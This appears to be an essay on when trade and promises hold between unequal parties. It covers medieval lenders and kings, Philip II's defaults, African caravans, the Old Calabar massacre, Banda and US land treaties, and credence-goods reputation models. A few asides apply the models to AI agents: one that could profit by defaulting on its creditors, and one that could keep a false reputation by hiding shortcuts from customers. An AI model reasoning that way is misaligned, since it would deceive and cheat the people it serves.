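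Rival merchants also had little reason to support one another. When Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137 over confiscations, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Guilds sometimes caused violence themselves. In 1162, about 1,000 Pisans in Constantinople attacked some 300 Genoese merchants and looted goods worth 30,000 bezants.

Some merchants also had armed support. When the ruler of Ceuta, in North Africa, confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, the Genoese fleet attacked him. Greif thinks such attacks were seldom practical, because defenders usually had the advantage in this period and distant ports were costly to reach. But Dessí and Ogilvie give enough examples from the Mediterranean to show that force was a real alternative for the great maritime cities. It is therefore hard to tell how much embargoes contributed to these merchants' safety abroad. The effect of an embargo is clearer in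 the case of the Maghribi traders. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on Jewish traders from 5% to 10%. The Maghribis sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he withdrew the increase after a year.

### Kings who seized their lenders' wealth

Lenders had more to fear from rulers than visiting merchants did, because a king could refuse to repay them and then seize their other property. Veitch (1986) says in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* that such seizures were common, and argues that earlier accounts paid too much attention to the kings and too little to why anyone dealt with them.

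Veitch argues that a king has no reason to default while he expects to borrow more than he pays in interest. Barzel (1992) objects in *Confiscation by the Ruler* that no lender could stay in business on those terms. A king who only borrows will default when he owes the most, and lenders who foresee this won't lend. Barzel argues that lenders are safer if the king also has an income he would lose by robbing them.

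His example is Jewish lending in England after the Norman Conquest of 1066. The church forbade Christians to charge interest to other Christians, and the crown largely enforced the ban. Jews could lend to Christians but were barred from most other business with them. Because they had little competition, they could charge high rates, typically about 43% a year compared with 23% to 37% in Italy. The king took much of the profit in tax, by one estimate £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century. That was about a seventh of royal revenue, though the share may be too high. If the king seized the loans, he could collect what the borrowers owed, but under the church's rules he could not go on lending at interest himself.

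Suppose the king could seize £20,000 today or collect £3,000 a year in tax for as long as the lenders stayed in business. At a discount factor of 0.9, seizing the money gains him £17,000 immediately but loses him £27,000 in future tax, so he leaves the lenders alone. Now suppose that new competitors push down interest rates and the tax falls to £1,500. He would then gain £18,500 and lose only £13,500, so he seizes the money. In the honesty condition, h has fallen. If the newcomers also lend to the king, u rises, which makes seizure still more attractive.

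Barzel argues that Italian lenders had this effect. They were lending in England by 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century. Canterbury's priory borrowed from Jews before 1244 and from Italians over the next fifty years. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' movable property, the first in a series of taxes that ruined the community. Edward I expelled its impoverished survivors in 1290. Veitch cites a rough estimate that all Jewish wealth in England was no more than £6,000 in 1274, whereas Italian merchants typically bought over £23,000 worth of English wool a year in the late thirteenth century. But by 1274 the crown had been draining Jewish wealth for 35 years, so the estimate doesn't show how rich the community was when the seizures began.

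The timing fits Barzel's theory, but he calls his evidence "rather spotty". He could not test whether the king's need for money, for example to fight wars, made confiscation more attractive, or explain why the Italians thought they were safe. Hostility to Jews was widespread, and Barzel suggests that Edward was yielding to it when he expelled them. Replacement lenders may have reduced what the king lost by persecuting Jews without being the main cause of the persecution. France may offer a parallel. The king there confiscated the property of Jews and of the Knights Templar, a religious order that had become a major lender, at about the same time. Italians had already taken on a large part of the lending business there too.

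The English case also shows how narrow this kind of protection was. The king protected the lenders while they were profitable to him, but even then he took much of their income. When their position worsened, they had few other trades to turn to, because the rules that made them valuable to the king had closed most other occupations to them.

### Philip II's defaults

Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, repeatedly defaulted on his bankers, but they kept lending to him. His debts reached nearly 60% of Spain's GDP, and he failed to honour them four times, according to Drelichman and Voth (2008) in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*. They note in a later book that he could borrow again within a year or two of each default.

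Drelichman and Voth studied 438 loan contracts and found that lending to Philip II was profitable even on worst-case assumptions, because what bankers earned in normal years more than covered their losses in the defaults. The bankers charged a premium in good times and in effect let him pay less in bad ones, as an insurer would. Drelichman and Voth found no support for two other explanations of the lending, that the bankers were irrational or that they could impose sanctions on him.

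Four defaults in 42 years is about one a decade. If each had cost lenders 40% of what he owed them, a premium of about four percentage points of interest a year would have made up for the losses. That would have protected a banker who lent over many years and could survive a default, but not one who put everything into a loan just before payments stopped.

Lenders who expect to lose part of their money still need the king to come back and settle. Drelichman and Voth argue that Philip did so because his Genoese bankers lent together and could cut off services that evened out his income and spending. If an outsider offered to replace them during a default, the Genoese could offer Philip better terms to default on the outsider and return to them. An outsider who foresaw this would not lend. Drelichman and Voth call this the "cheat the cheater" mechanism and credit it to Kletzer and Wright (2000).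 It solves the problem that embargo-breakers posed for merchant guilds, because it deters outsiders from dealing with the king during a default.

### A borrower who can save elsewhere

In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) made the main theoretical argument against relying on a borrower's reputation. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, the threat of losing access to credit isn't enough to make a small country repay its foreign debts, even if the country cares a great deal about the future. Lenders also need legal or other direct sanctions.

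Suppose a ruler's income alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. In each bad year he borrows 20 at 10% interest, and in the next good year he repays 22. If he defaults, nobody will ever lend to him again. But he can put 18.18 of the 22 he owes into savings abroad, also at 10%, and by the next bad year he will have the 20 he would have borrowed. He can save the same amount in every later good year, because he has no debt to repay. Defaulting therefore leaves him 3.82 better off in each good year and no worse off in bad ones.

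Default is profitable even if the ruler earns no interest on his savings. If he kept coins in a chest, he would set aside 20 in each good year, which is still less than 22. Default becomes unprofitable only if the savings lose more than about 9% of their value a year. When bad years come unpredictably, savings alone may run out, so he must also be able to buy insurance abroad, paid for in advance. Lenders who know he can do all this will refuse to lend.

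In the honesty condition, h is the value of continuing to borrow and repay, and u is what the defaulter can get from his own savings and insurance. Here u is greater than h, so the right-hand side of the condition is negative and the borrower does better to default, however patient he is and even if he is certain to be caught. The same would be true of an AI agent that owed people money but could store its own wealth and buy everything it needed elsewhere.

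Bulow and Rogoff conclude that countries repay because creditors can hurt them in other ways. A legal sanction works like the court penalty F because it imposes a loss that savings can't make up for. Medieval lenders could rarely impose such a sanction on a king, and Drelichman and Voth did not find that sanctions explained Philip's borrowing.

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, accept the result for a government whose default affects only its reputation as a borrower. They argue that a default can also make it look untrustworthy in other relationships, and that the prospect of this wider loss can support large debts. Suppose the ruler in the example has an alliance worth 3 a year and would lose it if he defaulted. Every two years he would save 3.82 but lose 6, so he would repay. This works only if his allies judge him by how he treats his creditors, and if he can't easily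 replace those allies.

The other main reply questions whether a ruler who defaults can save and insure safely. He has to trust a banker abroad with his money, and that banker may have no more reason to keep a promise than the ruler did. If the old lenders can also make it unprofitable for anyone else to serve him, u stays low. Drelichman and Voth's account of the Genoese bankers supports this reply, but the bankers' hold over the king depends on their coalition staying together and on no other group being able to provide the same services.

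## What happened when armed traders dealt with weaker communities?

In nineteenth-century west central Africa, armed caravans came to villages for ivory, rubber and beeswax. Villagers could not avoid the caravans the way a merchant could avoid a ruler who had robbed him, and they usually could not defeat them either. The two sides often traded anyway, for reasons that had little to do with reputation. In other places, armed buyers who had been paying for goods began to seize them, usually after some other change in circumstances.

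### Villages that could not leave

The caravans travelled between the Angolan coast and the country around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, according to Leeson. Caravans were usually stronger than the villages they visited, partly because villages could get guns only from the caravans, which seldom supplied them. Caravans could also fetch more men from the coast before a raid and flee there afterwards. Villagers rarely travelled far from home, and no chief or governor had authority over both sides.

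A boycott can't protect a village from a caravan that can return to plunder it, but Leeson argues that the village still controls how much it produces. In his model, the village first decides whether to produce a surplus for trade or barely enough to live on. The caravan then chooses whether to stay home, trade or plunder, and plunder always succeeds. The payoffs below are invented but fit his assumptions.

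| | Caravan stays at home | Caravan trades | Caravan plunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Village produces a surplus** | village 5, caravan 4 | village 8, caravan 6 | village −5, caravan 9 |
| **Village produces only enough to live on** | village 3, caravan 4 | village 4, caravan 2 | village −3, caravan 3 |

The caravan plunders any surplus the village has, because it gets 9 from plunder and only 6 from trade. If there is no surplus, it stays at home, because a poor village isn't worth the journey. The village therefore keeps itself poor and gets 3, while the caravan gets 4. With trade, the village would have got 8 and the caravan 6.

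### Selling goods that did not exist yet

Buying on credit made villages harder to rob. A village kept its stocks low, took cloth, tobacco or alcohol from the caravan at once, and promised ivory or rubber later. The caravan couldn't steal rubber that nobody had collected yet, and it couldn't easily take back its own goods because the villagers soon used them up.

The caravan has to wait for its payment, so a trade that would be worth E on the spot is worth only δE. Let H be what the caravan gets by staying at home. It will trade on credit if

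δ ≥ H/E.

With the payoffs in the table, H is 4 and E is 6, so δ must be at least 2/3. A caravan with a δ of 0.5 stays at home, because trading with the village and raiding it would each be worth only 3.

The caravan's strength made ordinary trade impossible, but it also gives the village a reason to keep its promise, which makes the promise believable. If the village delivers, it ends up with 8. If it has nothing ready when the caravan returns, the caravan plunders its small stock, and the village ends up with 8 − 3δ.

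Reputation deters cheating by increasing what a cheat stands to lose later. Credit instead reduces b, the immediate gain from cheating, until robbery is worth less than staying at home. Leeson stresses that his mechanism doesn't depend on reputation or repeated play, so a caravan would behave the same way even if no other village ever heard what it had done. In practice the two sides did meet repeatedly. In *Self-enforcing arrangements in African political economy*, Leeson (2005) explains that middlemen had to come back for each instalment and needed their debtors alive and healthy enough to produce it.

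Travellers' reports support the main points. Paul Pogge, who visited the region, wrote that traders paid elephant hunters in advance for an agreed number of tusks and then waited "for months and years". The timing also fits. Travellers rarely mentioned such credit in the first half of the nineteenth century, when slaves were the main export, but often mentioned it in the second half, after the abolition of slave trading in Angola in 1836, as ivory, rubber and wax became more important. But hunters and rubber collectors may also have needed advances to support themselves on long expeditions, so the timing alone can't show that villages used credit to avoid robbery.

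A second caravan could have stolen the goods that a village had gathered for the first. Leeson thinks this was difficult, because the thieves would have had to know when the goods were ready and because creditors had reason to protect their debtors. His example of such protection is weak, because the people in it were avenging their own losses rather than defending a village. Chiefs and traders from Bihe, in Angola, arranged for three caravans to be plundered because they felt cheated in their dealings with a man named Msidi.

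Credit also doesn't guarantee a good price. A caravan with no competitors could have paid a village only slightly more than it would get from subsistence living. Some villages did much better. Verney Lovett Cameron, a British explorer, complained of people so well supplied with cloth that they would sell him nothing or "asked higher prices than we could afford".

### People and livestock

Credit protected ivory, rubber and wax from seizure because someone still had to hunt, tap or gather them. It gave much less protection to people and cattle, which a caravan could seize at once. Debt could even lead to seizure. When a chief couldn't repay a trader known as Hassani of Dugumbe, the trader took ten men and ten goats.

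Suppose a village's people and cattle raise the value of a raid from 3 to 5. A caravan now trades only if its δ is at least 5/6. All less patient caravans plunder, including those that would otherwise have stayed home.

Leeson argues that vulnerable villages responded by demanding tribute before they would trade. A patient caravan, with a δ of 0.95, values trade on credit at 5.7 and a raid at 5, so it will pay up to 0.7 to be allowed to trade. If one caravan in ten robs the village of 3, a tribute of 0.33 from each of the other nine covers the loss. If one in four does, each of the other three would have to pay 1, which is more than even a caravan this patient will pay.

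Tribute was therefore a risk premium, an extra charge that honest caravans paid to cover losses caused by dishonest ones. It compensated a village for robbery but did not prevent it, and it couldn't make up for a villager whom a caravan had carried off. Villages often took tribute as things the next raiders couldn't use, such as alcohol, a novelty like a watch, or an ox they slaughtered immediately. Besides refusing credit, a chief could put pressure on a caravan by withholding guides or the canoe it needed to cross a river.

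Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. They probably saw more of the villages that had survived than of those that caravans had destroyed, but they still described plenty of violence. Cameron wrote that caravans "profited by rapine and robbery" where people had no guns, and that the men of some caravans were unpaid but could loot the country they passed through. Credit and tribute let some villages trade, but the reports can't show how many others these practices failed to protect.

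### A massacre between trading partners

At Old Calabar, in what is now south-east Nigeria, European captains advanced goods to African merchants, who used them to buy slaves. Under a practice called pawnship, a merchant secured this credit by leaving people, sometimes his own relatives, with the captain as a pledge that he would deliver the slaves. Austin (2009), in *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions*, describes pawns and networks of trust as the main foundations of credit in West Africa before colonial rule. But Lovejoy and Richardson (2001) found that European merchants apparently held no pawns at Bonny, on the Angolan coast or, after 1727, at Ouidah.

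Pawns protected the lender, but the borrower still had to trust the captain not to sail away with them. A captain who hoped to return had a reason not to. None of this protected the captives, who were the goods in this trade and not parties to it.

By August 1767, trade at Old Calabar had almost stopped. Old Town and its neighbour New Town were in conflict, and neither let the other's canoes pass freely on the river. The captains of seven large ships were waiting, each hoping to buy 500 slaves. They also resented the Robin Johns, Old Town's leading family. Times Higher Education's *Enslaved slavers turn on dirty trade when free* (2005), a book review, attributes the captains' plot partly to the family's harsh treatment of British traders.

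*Slave Trading as a Corporate Criminal Conspiracy* (Sweet, 2023) describes how ship captains offered to mediate between two rival towns and then attacked one side. The Robin Johns had long dealt with captains from Bristol, who promised them safety, and this familiarity made them easier to trap. They came with ten canoes and more than 300 men, and dined peacefully with their rivals from New Town on the ship of Ambrose Lace, a Liverpool captain. The next morning, crews attacked the guests on several ships and opened fire on the canoes. Sailors and New Town men killed nearly 400 people, and some captains carried survivors away as slaves.

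The killers' trade then grew. Liverpool sent 34 ships to Old Calabar from 1760 to 1767 and 78 in the eight years after the massacre. Merchants from New Town and nearby Creek Town took over most of the supply. The Liverpool ship *Dobson* bought 565 slaves in 1769 and 1770, only one of them from an Old Town trader.

Old Town was too weak to organize a boycott. Instead, Orrock Robin John wrote to a Bristol merchant asking for more ships, and promised safety even to James Bivins, the captain who had carried off two of his relatives. In the honesty condition, the captains' outside option, u, was high because another town was eager to supply them, and their immediate gain, b, was high because they could sell their trading partners.

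The massacre also damaged Bristol's trade. Its merchants had dealt mainly with the Robin Johns, and afterward they did very little business at Old Calabar. The Bristol captains wanted to fill their ships that season, and much of the later loss fell on other people in the city. Even if a firm or a port has good reason to protect its reputation, the person acting for it may not.

*Trust, Pawnship, and Atlantic History* (Lovejoy and Richardson, 1999) describes British dealings with Old Calabar as a series of adjustments to economic and political change. The massacre changed who could trade there but did not end the trade.

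### Competition between buyers

A weaker seller usually gains from having more than one buyer. In North America, the Hudson's Bay Company, which received its English charter in 1670, bought furs from Indigenous hunters at posts along Hudson Bay. Carlos notes in a history of the fur trade that the company competed with the French there, with varying intensity, for about a century. The company's posts were fixed, but hunters could travel to sell their furs to either buyer.

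Carlos and Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, compared the areas around three of the company's posts. Managers raised fur prices at Albany and York, where the French competed, while prices were steadier at Churchill, which had no French competition. The higher prices improved the hunters' terms but also led them to take more beaver. Carlos and Lewis's simulations show overharvesting around Albany and York, which depleted the animals the hunters depended on for future trade.

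Some sellers found it hard to sell elsewhere. According to a textbook from eCampusOntario, the company paid hunters in credit that they could spend only at the post where they had sold their furs. The company began paying cash only in the late nineteenth century, when the railway was bringing rival traders closer. A lack of competitors therefore gave the company more control over its suppliers. But it still needed them to trap animals and bring in the furs, and seizing one season's catch would have discouraged them from bringing in the next.

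On the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, competition among foreign buyers helped provoke a conquest. The islands were then the world's only source of nutmeg and mace. The Dutch East India Company pressed island leaders into agreements to sell to it alone, but islanders kept selling to English and Asian merchants, who brought them food and cloth. In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the company's governor-general, invaded. His forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of a population usually estimated at about 15,000. The company divided the land into plantations, which Dutch settlers ran with slave labour.

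The Dutch wanted to control the world's supply of nutmeg, and every sale to a competitor undermined that control. They could also replace the islanders with other workers, so destroying the community did not mean losing the harvest permanently. A second buyer gave the Bandanese better terms but also made conquest more valuable to the Dutch.

The English East India Company bought cotton cloth in Bengal from weavers who worked with money advanced by merchants. In the early eighteenth century, it competed with Dutch, French and Asian buyers, so a weaver who disliked its terms could look for another buyer. The Company gained political control with its victory at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 it acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Its agents then pressed weavers to accept advances, restricted their sales to competitors and often paid them less than other buyers would have.

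Kranton and Swamy (2008), in *Contracts, Hold-Up, and Exports*, analyse these dealings as two commitment problems. The company and its agents might not pay what they had promised, and a weaver might take an advance and sell the cloth to someone else. Being free to leave lets a weaver escape a dishonest buyer but also lets him cheat an honest one, so a buyer that can stop him leaving can collect its cloth but can also underpay him.

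Credit protected the weaker side in west central Africa, but a similar contract in Bengal tied weavers to a single buyer. The African caravans left after making an advance and had to hope that the village would produce something. In Bengal, the company governed the place where the weavers lived, so it could supervise their work and punish those who sold elsewhere. It still needed skilled weavers, which may be why it mainly used its power to coerce them and keep their pay low rather than to remove them.

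### When force became cheaper

Settlers in the United States wanted land, and they did not need the people living on it to make use of it. Even so, for decades the government obtained land mostly by treaty. It had little money and feared a war with Native nations. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that sending troops against trespassing settlers would be cheaper than fighting the war those settlers would provoke.

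Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why treaties gave way to battles. War destroys lives and property, so both sides should be able to do better by agreeing on a price. According to a *New York Times* summary of their data, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. Another summary of the article, Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830.

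Anderson and McChesney's main explanation is that a larger standing army let settlers who wanted land lobby the government to fight for it at other people's expense. Previously, settlers had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Anderson and McChesney add, in a passage quoted by Consortium News, that an army "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare".

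Suppose that a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers and that a war to take it would cost them 70. They would rather buy the land at any price below 70. If the owners would rather fight than accept less than 30, any price between 30 and 70 suits both sides. But if taxpayers elsewhere cover 50 of the war's cost, the settlers will pay no more than 20 for the land. No price then suits both sides, although the war is as destructive as before.

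Cheaper force can also do harm without a battle. If the owners in this example would accept as little as 10, they would still sell peacefully, but for at most 20 instead of up to 70. Wood (1992) concludes in *The elasticity of force* that the government used its military superiority to reduce the prices it paid for Native land. A count of treaties and battles misses this harm because it includes sales under threat as peaceful exchanges.

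The treaties suggest that terms worsened before the fighting increased. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) summarizes his computer analysis of the language of about 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911, which he placed on a scale of harshness. The average agreement became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew more powerful. The 1871 reform that ended the president's right to negotiate such treaties made little difference.

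That reform also complicates the comparison of battles with treaties. After Congress ended formal treaty-making, there were no new treaties to count, even if negotiations continued in another form. The surge in battles is therefore better evidence than the decline in treaties that force was replacing bargaining.

According to *When Numbers Make Bad History* (2008), a History News Network blog post, the number of regular soldiers is a poor guide to early American military power because the country also used state troops, Native allies and settler paramilitaries. The paramilitaries received federal money for raids, so some settlers were already passing on the cost of violence before the army grew. This weakens the claim that the standing army was the turning point, but it fits the broader argument that people fight more readily when someone else pays.

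The army's effect is hard to isolate because the population and the demand for land also grew over the same period. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains dates the shift in the balance of population to the years after 1812. It describes a "buyer's market" in which Native sellers, poor and under pressure from settlers, rarely had any choice but to sell. It says the government often obtained their consent through fraud and duress, and gives the Lakota's surrender of the Black Hills in 1877 as an example.

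### Why trade broke down

Trade held up best where the stronger side wanted something only the weaker side's continued work could provide. Caravans needed people to hunt elephants and tap rubber, and the Hudson's Bay Company needed trappers. But the captains at Old Calabar could turn to another town, the Dutch could bring in slaves to harvest nutmeg, and American settlers wanted the land without its owners. In these last three cases, the stronger side could remove its trading partners and still get what it wanted.

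The company needed the weavers of Bengal, which gave it a reason to keep them working but did not ensure that it treated them well. Their pay also depended on whether they could leave or sell to someone else. Competition was not reliable protection either. It raised the prices paid to hunters at York, but at Banda it threatened a monopoly that the Dutch were willing to fight for.

These cases can't show how often strong traders turn on weak ones. Scholars chose them because they are dramatic, puzzling or unusually well documented, and a village that traded peacefully for generations may have left no record. The causes also overlap. At Old Calabar, trade had stalled, a rival town was ready to help, and the captains had grievances, so no single change clearly explains the massacre.

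All the parties were also human, so even the strongest traders needed food, could die in a fight, and depended on people who might refuse to help them. The captain of the *Concord*, a Bristol ship at Old Calabar, took no part in the attack. When Bivins ordered his chief mate to hand over a captive for New Town's men to kill, the mate refused, and Bivins had to come back and hand the captive over himself. Lace, who Sweet thinks organized the massacre, later persuaded the other captains not to surrender any more prisoners to New Town, because he feared criminal charges in England.

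## Does reputation work when one side knows far more than the other?

A mechanic can't force a car owner to come back, but the owner often can't tell whether the mechanic cheated him. He knows that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new gearbox or only a tightened bolt. So a seller can take advantage of customers even if it has no power over them, and they may keep coming back.

### Goods that customers cannot judge

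Economists call such repairs credence goods. Buyers can see how useful a credence good is to them but can't judge whether it was the type or quality they needed (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city are other examples. Wine is different, because buyers know how good it was once they drink it.

A dishonest mechanic can replace more parts than necessary (overtreatment), charge for a part he never replaced (overcharging), or do too little for the car to work properly (undertreatment). Only undertreatment gives the owner an obvious reason to complain. After overtreatment or overcharging, the owner drives away in a working car and may well recommend the garage to friends.

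The honesty condition needs another term to cover these cases. Honest repairs sometimes fail too, so a failure doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Let a be the chance that an honest round looks like a cheat, and suppose customers leave for good after any round that looks like one. Honesty then pays if

b − h ≤ δ(q − a)(h − u)/(1 − δ + δa).

When a is zero, this is the original condition. Suppose a garage earns 1 from an honest repair and 2 from a skimped one, has no other business, and has a δ of 0.9. One honest repair in ten fails. If 40% of skimped repairs fail, the right-hand side is 1.42, more than the gain of 1 from skimping, so the garage stays honest. If only 15% fail, the right-hand side is 0.24 and skimping is more profitable. Overcharging doesn't affect whether the car runs, so q equals a, the right-hand side is zero, and no amount of patience would keep the garage honest.

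An expert can also choose how to cheat. A mechanic who knows which shortcuts will go unnoticed can take only those, so customers may miss most deliberate fraud even if they catch most careless work.

### A laboratory market

Dulleck and colleagues tested four remedies with 936 students. Each group had four sellers and four customers, who played 16 rounds. In each round, a customer was equally likely to need a minor treatment, which cost the seller 2, or a major one, which cost 6. Customers gained 10 from a sufficient treatment and nothing from an insufficient one. Sellers posted a price for each treatment. If a customer agreed to trade, the seller learned which treatment the customer needed, then chose which one to provide and which price to charge. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6.

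Under liability, the seller had to provide a sufficient treatment. Under verifiability, customers could see which treatment they had received, and the seller could charge only for that one. Reputation meant that customers could recognise sellers they had met before. Competition meant that they could compare all four sellers' prices and choose one. Dulleck and colleagues tried every combination, and these are some of the results:

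| Remedy | Customers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 62% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 79% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% | 62% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | ruled out |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | ruled out | 75% |

Only liability made much difference to efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants obtained. Sellers under liability still overcharged in three-quarters of the cases where they could, but customers earned an average of 2.12 a round, more than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out.

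Reputation increased trade and reduced overcharging, but it didn't reduce undertreatment. Sellers' average profit rose from 2.69 to 3.21. Customers' average profit was 0.75 with reputation and 1.00 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Customers would have done better not to trade in either case, but being able to recognise sellers apparently made them more willing to do so.

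This was a hard test for reputation because everyone knew that the market would close after 16 rounds, and standard theory predicts that reputation alone has no effect in that case. The computer also matched people at random, so a customer could expect to meet each seller only about four times. Customers never learned how a seller had treated others. They could infer undertreatment from their own payoffs, so ignorance can't be the whole reason it continued, but they had only a weak way to punish it.

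Reputation did better when customers could see what they had bought (verifiability). In that condition, adding both reputation and competition cut undertreatment from 60% to 36% and raised efficiency from 16% to 46%, still only about half of what liability achieved alone. Dulleck and colleagues also cite an experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2007) in which reputation made trade in experience goods, such as wine, more efficient.

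With no remedy in place, 27% of sellers still provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, but customers couldn't tell which sellers these were. In the markets with neither reputation nor liability, customers traded in only 32% of the rounds right after they received too little treatment, compared with 57% after a sufficient treatment. They usually faced a different seller in the next round, so honest sellers lost business because of dishonest ones.

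Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, ran another laboratory market in which experts could build reputations. They found significantly more fraud when experts competed on price than when prices were fixed. Falling prices discouraged experts from competing on quality.

### Garages and emissions tests

In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) tested this question at real garages. Undercover researchers brought in a test vehicle, so Schneider could compare each mechanic's work with what the car needed. In matched pairs of visits, they posed either as one-time customers or as likely repeat customers. Overtreatment and undertreatment were both widespread, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the outcome.

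A customer's promise to return raises the value of future trade, but it doesn't make him better at spotting a bad repair. The honesty condition therefore predicts that the promise will change little if the mechanic thinks the customer won't notice one. Schneider's result fits this prediction, although the mechanics may also have doubted that the customer would return, and a modest effect might not have been statistically significant.

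Customers respond strongly when they get a clear result. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emissions inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also depended on a firm's failure rate among all its customers. An inspector who failed sound cars to sell repairs would therefore lose business, but one who passed polluting cars would gain it, because drivers respond to whether they pass, not to whether the test was accurate.

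### What a patient seller can gain

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) shows how valuable a reputation can be when customers see how a seller behaves. Suppose a garage can work carefully or carelessly. Each customer orders a full or a basic service without knowing whether the garage will be careful, but everyone finds out afterwards.

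| | Customer orders full service | Customer orders basic service |
|---|---|---|
| **Garage works carefully** | garage 2, customer 3 | garage 0, customer 2 |
| **Garage works carelessly** | garage 3, customer 0 | garage 1, customer 1 |

Careless work always earns the garage 1 more than careful work. In a single visit, the customer therefore expects careless work and orders the basic service, and both get 1.

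Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the owner is the honest kind, who always works carefully. A customer orders the basic service only if he thinks careful work is no more than 50% likely. If the work then turns out to be careful, the probability that the owner is honest at least doubles. After six such surprises it is at least 64%, and every later customer orders the full service. An owner who is not the honest kind can therefore imitate one and have at most six poor rounds. With a δ of 0.99, this is worth at least as much as a steady 1.88 a round. With a δ of 0.9, the minimum is only 1.06, hardly more than the garage would earn without a reputation.

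The folk theorem allows both good and bad outcomes. Fudenberg and Levine's result rules out outcomes that are bad for a patient seller, even if customers start out almost certain that it is dishonest. This holds only if customers can see what the seller does even when they don't trust it, which they couldn't in the rose trade.

The theorem assumes a patient seller who stays in business for a long time and impatient customers who each buy once or care only about the present purchase. It also assumes that customers learn from a complete and accurate record of the seller's conduct, so fake reviews or a change of name would undermine the argument. A long-lived AI agent that sold to millions of occasional customers could fit these assumptions well if its customers could judge what they bought. If the customers are patient too, the result can fail, as Schmidt (1993) showed in *Reputation and Equilibrium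 Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*.

The theorem also guarantees an income only to the patient side. In the example, customers gain too, getting 3 instead of 1. But the garage would earn more from a reputation for working carefully just over half the time. Customers would still order the full service, and the garage would average almost 2.5 while they averaged only about 1.5. Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to such reputations in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). A patient bargainer might likewise want a reputation for never accepting less than 90% of the gains from a deal.

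### Why a false reputation runs out

Customers usually see the result of the work but not the work itself. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) found that a seller cannot keep up a false reputation forever under these conditions.

Suppose 90% of careful repairs succeed and 60% of careless ones do. Customers are 99.9% sure that the garage is honest. A single failure lowers that only to 99.6%, since honest garages have failures too, so one careless job does little harm to the garage's reputation. But if the garage is careless every time, after about 22 jobs customers will typically think it as likely to be dishonest as honest.

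The general proof relies on the same temptation to cheat. If customers remained unsure forever, they would have to expect a dishonest seller to behave just like an honest one. They would then have no reason to treat a bad result as evidence of dishonesty, so the dishonest seller could gain by cheating, and customers would eventually be able to identify it from its results.

This requires customers to learn from the whole public record, and conduct to have some effect on the results they see. If careful and careless work produce identical results, customers never learn. Even when the results differ, there is no limit on how long learning can take. If careless repairs succeed 85% of the time instead of 60%, customers need about 560 jobs to reach the same level of doubt. Even at a δ of 0.99, income that far in the future is worth less than half a percent of its face value today, so the garage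 has almost no reason to care about it. A seller that understands its product well enough to choose shortcuts with little visible effect can therefore profit from a false reputation for a very long time.

The two theorems are compatible. A patient seller can earn a great deal from its reputation before customers learn what it is really like, and honest trade can continue after they do. Customers may know that the garage would cheat if it could and still keep it honest by leaving after bad results, as long as the honesty condition holds.

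### Does the better reasoner always win?

These theorems assume that customers draw the right conclusion from everything they see, but real customers forget things and overlook patterns. A far stronger AI agent might also be able to predict what they will do. How much the agent gains from these advantages depends on whether the two sides' interests are entirely opposed.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so their interests are opposed. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) studied repeated games of this kind between players of unequal complexity, treating each player as a simple machine with a limited number of internal states that determine its next move. Ben-Porath found that the larger machine gains a lasting advantage only if it is exponentially larger, because the smaller one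 can choose a long random pattern at the start and keep repeating it.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the opponent needs little memory. A machine with 1,024 states can repeat a pattern of 1,024 moves. An opponent that records the whole pattern needs 2 to the power of 1,024 states, but that takes only 1,024 bits of memory, far less than any phone has. Genuine randomness is a better defence, because someone who tosses a fair coin every round will break even on average against any opponent, however intelligent.

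In trade, both sides lose if there is no deal, and this can favour the side that can't adapt. *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) pairs a player limited to a finite machine with an opponent that has no limits. It assumes that the machine can return to any of its states, so no experiment by the opponent does permanent damage. The opponent can therefore work out how the machine behaves and choose the best response to it. In a game like matching pennies, the limited player then loses badly. But when both sides can gain, the limited player can choose a machine that makes generosity the opponent's best response.

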